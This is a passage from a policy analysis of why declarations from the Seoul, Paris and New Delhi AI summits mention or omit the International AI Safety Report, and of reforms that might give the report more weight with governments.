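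The host's agenda is the explanation best supported by evidence from outside the four texts. Velasco and colleagues, who consulted organisers of earlier summits, write that each summit's focus "has largely followed the host country's national priorities". An earlier meeting in India fits this pattern. Ministers from 29 countries in the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi in December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper that questions the new enthusiasm for safety, describes their declaration as more "pro-innovation" than Bletchley's. The partnership had a broader remit than the Bletchley summit, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the difference appeared more than a year before the US government changed.

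However, a summit can have innovation on its agenda and still name the report. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about the technology, dates the first signs of the turn towards innovation to Seoul, where the hosts added it to the agenda. Governments at Seoul discussed innovation and named the report in the same document, and the later hosts could have done the same.

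The number of signatories explains vague promises better than it explains why a declaration doesn't name the report. Laura Caroli of CSIS writes that the presence of more than 100 countries in Paris made consensus "much more difficult", and Velasco and colleagues warn that opening the summits to every country risks "watered-down outcomes". But countries need almost no consensus to note that a report exists. The nine governments behind the Paris Call should have found it easy to mention the report, although four of them (Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone) had no nominee on its panel.

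Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, puts more weight on great-power politics. He contrasts Kamala Harris, who as US vice president in 2023 wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with her successor, JD Vance, who came to Paris to talk about opportunity. The timing fits this explanation, but the Paris drafts give little sign that France left the report out to please Washington. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* treats the new administration as one part of a wider change, also driven by commercial interests and competition with China, which became more urgent when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. That competition could have pushed several governments towards growth whoever was US president, but nine of them still wrote about loss of control in November 2026.

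Late publication is a popular complaint, but it fits worst of the explanations in the table. Governments named the report at Seoul, where the gap between publication and summit was shortest, and omitted it from the Paris Call, where the gap was longest. Drafters did have little time to use the report's contents. EU delegations had a draft of the Paris Statement before the full report came out, and the New Delhi text was nearly final a week after the 2026 edition was published. Most signatories also had no panel member who could have seen the report earlier. This could explain why neither text includes any of the report's findings, but not why the title is missing, because the leaders at Seoul named a full report that did not exist yet. Length is no better an explanation, since the 2026 edition was considerably shorter than its predecessor and did not fare better.

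The UN Panel probably drew some attention away from the report. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits and relying on existing multilateral commitments, including the Panel. Officials who thought this way had little reason to promote the summits' report. But governments did not name the Panel in New Delhi or in the Paris Call, which suggests that they had not simply replaced one scientific body with the other. The Panel had a clearer effect on the report's scope.

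### How little four texts can settle

Only the explanation in the table's last row fits all four texts. The UK commissioned the report and co-hosted Seoul, the only one of the four meetings where governments named the report. This explanation is plausible because a co-host can put a sentence into the first draft, while other delegations have to ask for one. But it is easy to think of after reading the texts, and there is no direct evidence that British officials wrote the Seoul passages.

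An explanation that fits all four texts has only weak evidence behind it. If it did no better than a coin toss on each text, it would still get all four right one time in sixteen. With six independent explanations like this, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 32%. People also choose their explanations after seeing the results, which makes a good fit even weaker evidence.

The cases also make it hard to separate causes. Between Seoul and Paris, the host, the number of signatories, the US government and the plans for a UN Panel all changed. Any of these changes could have caused the omission, alone or together. The texts are not independent either, because many of the same governments signed several of them, France hosted two of the meetings, and drafters usually start by reading the previous text.

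The table counts against some explanations. Late publication cannot be the main reason for the missing title, and the UN Panel did not take over the report's place in the texts. The host's control over the agenda remains the most credible general cause, because Velasco and her colleagues reached it from evidence other than these omissions, but it does not explain the Paris Call on its own. The 2027 summit in Geneva will be a modest further test. Switzerland, the host, has a nominee on the panel. If the summit's declaration names the report, the idea that only the UK can secure a mention will be wrong.

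### Publishing earlier

An edition published in November, for a summit in February, would reach governments before they had a draft declaration, but its science would be older by the time they met. Writing on the 2025 edition stopped 67 days before the Paris summit opened. Publishing two months sooner would have raised that to about four months, in which time a new model can make a chapter out of date. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, had already raised the need for speed in comments that the University of Oxford (2023) published the day after the Bletchley summit. He said that the report could play a role like the IPCC's, and that a key to its success would be producing findings faster than the IPCC does.

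Bengio's team published the two key updates months before the New Delhi summit, and the signatories mentioned neither. The updates had less publicity than a full edition, so they are not a perfect comparison, but their absence suggests that publishing the full report earlier probably wouldn't be enough to get it mentioned. An earlier date would help governments that already want to use the findings more than it would help those that don't.

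### Adding policy options

In New Delhi, Bengio suggested a step between the science and political decisions, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Scientists, economists and social scientists would set out reasonable options for policymakers, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. On incident reporting, for instance, they might compare a voluntary scheme, a legal duty and no scheme at all, and give evidence of how each had worked in other industries.

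This would give the drafters of a declaration something they could adopt. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister, said in the same session that policymakers have to turn safety findings into "operable guardrails", usually standards or laws. A list of options would shorten that step.

Alondra Nelson was more attached to the report's existing approach. Earlier in the session, she had argued that states have different concerns and that the report should not direct them, and she pointed out that its sections already end with some implications for policy. According to Digital Watch's summary, she and Bengio both proposed the new layer, but in the transcript only Bengio does. When her turn came, she talked about public funding for research and standards for evaluating models.

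The main drawback is political, because whoever draws up the list decides which options count as reasonable, and a government that dislikes licensing will object to its inclusion. The co-chairs of the UN Panel, including Bengio, avoided recommendations for a similar reason. The evidence would also be weaker. Bengio told the same audience that scientists should claim only what they are "totally sure about", and forecasts of what a law will do rarely meet that standard. If a separate team published the options in a separate document, there would be less damage to the report if governments disliked them. Bengio would be an awkward choice to lead that team, since he has publicly campaigned for some of the measures it would have to compare.

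Bommasani would also leave the report as it is. He calls it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, though he later helped write the 2026 edition. He thinks NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, should take on the separate task of building agreement among scientists. The report could then pass on the results. He admits that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, which would give governments an easy reason to discount its conclusions.

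### Asking governments to approve a summary

If governments approved a summary of the report line by line, as they do for IPCC reports, they would find it harder to treat the findings as someone else's opinion. But they could also remove sentences, and the passages on loss of control would be obvious candidates because experts disagree about that risk. Approval would also be slow, and the field changes within months.

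Government approval of the summary would not guarantee that a summit declaration mentions the report, as the dispute at Katowice showed. The United States no longer nominates a panel member, so the governments would also have to decide whether a summary without US approval was worth having.

A milder reform would involve governments at the beginning of the process instead of the end. Bommasani attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments helping to choose the experts and set the scope of the work, while the scientists remain independent. Under the AI report's 2024 rules, the chair chooses the experts and sets the scope. If governments agreed on the questions each year, they would have more reason to read the answers, and the writers could keep control of the text. Governments might keep awkward questions off the list, so the chair would need the right to add some.

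### A standing agenda item

The most direct remedy is to require discussion of the report at every summit. Velasco and colleagues propose a two-track structure that would come close to this. The first track, for countries and companies leading in advanced AI, would cover governance and safety, with an agenda set by a steering committee. In the second, the host would choose the topics and invite a wider group. One of their proposed calendars includes a technical meeting between annual summits, where the core countries would discuss an interim version of the report and prepare for the next summit.

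Hosts would lose some of the freedom that makes a summit worth organising, and the memo acknowledges that this freedom has helped secure the attention of heads of government. Extra meetings would be hard on countries with small delegations. The first track would also be exclusive. The memo's tentative list has 15 countries and the EU, with none from Africa or Latin America. Switzerland is not on it either, although the memo would reserve hosting for first-track countries.

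Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They find that the summits still depend on agendas set by the host and on an ad hoc secretariat, which limits their long-term effect on policy. They repeat the case for two tracks and for technical meetings. These judgements are informed but not disinterested, since Bengio and two members of the report's secretariat co-wrote the update and Velasco helped to write the report's 2026 edition. Hosts are already in place through 2028, and they have little reason to give up control of their own events.

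A guaranteed hearing also has limits, as the UN Panel's experience in Geneva showed. But an agenda item would at least oblige governments to respond in public, and any silence would be noticed. It would be easier to accept a lighter version, in which each host presents the report at the ministers' session and records the response in a chair's summary. Unlike a declaration, a chair's summary does not need every government's agreement. This would take about an hour of the ministers' time.

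Outside groups could do part of this without asking the hosts. Partnership on AI plans to track progress on past and future summit commitments, and to hold regular calls before the Geneva summit to prepare recommendations for the Swiss government. It has no authority over anyone, and its partners include companies whose promises it would be checking. But a public record of what governments promised at Seoul would have made it harder for the Paris organisers to let the plan for risk thresholds lapse without explanation.
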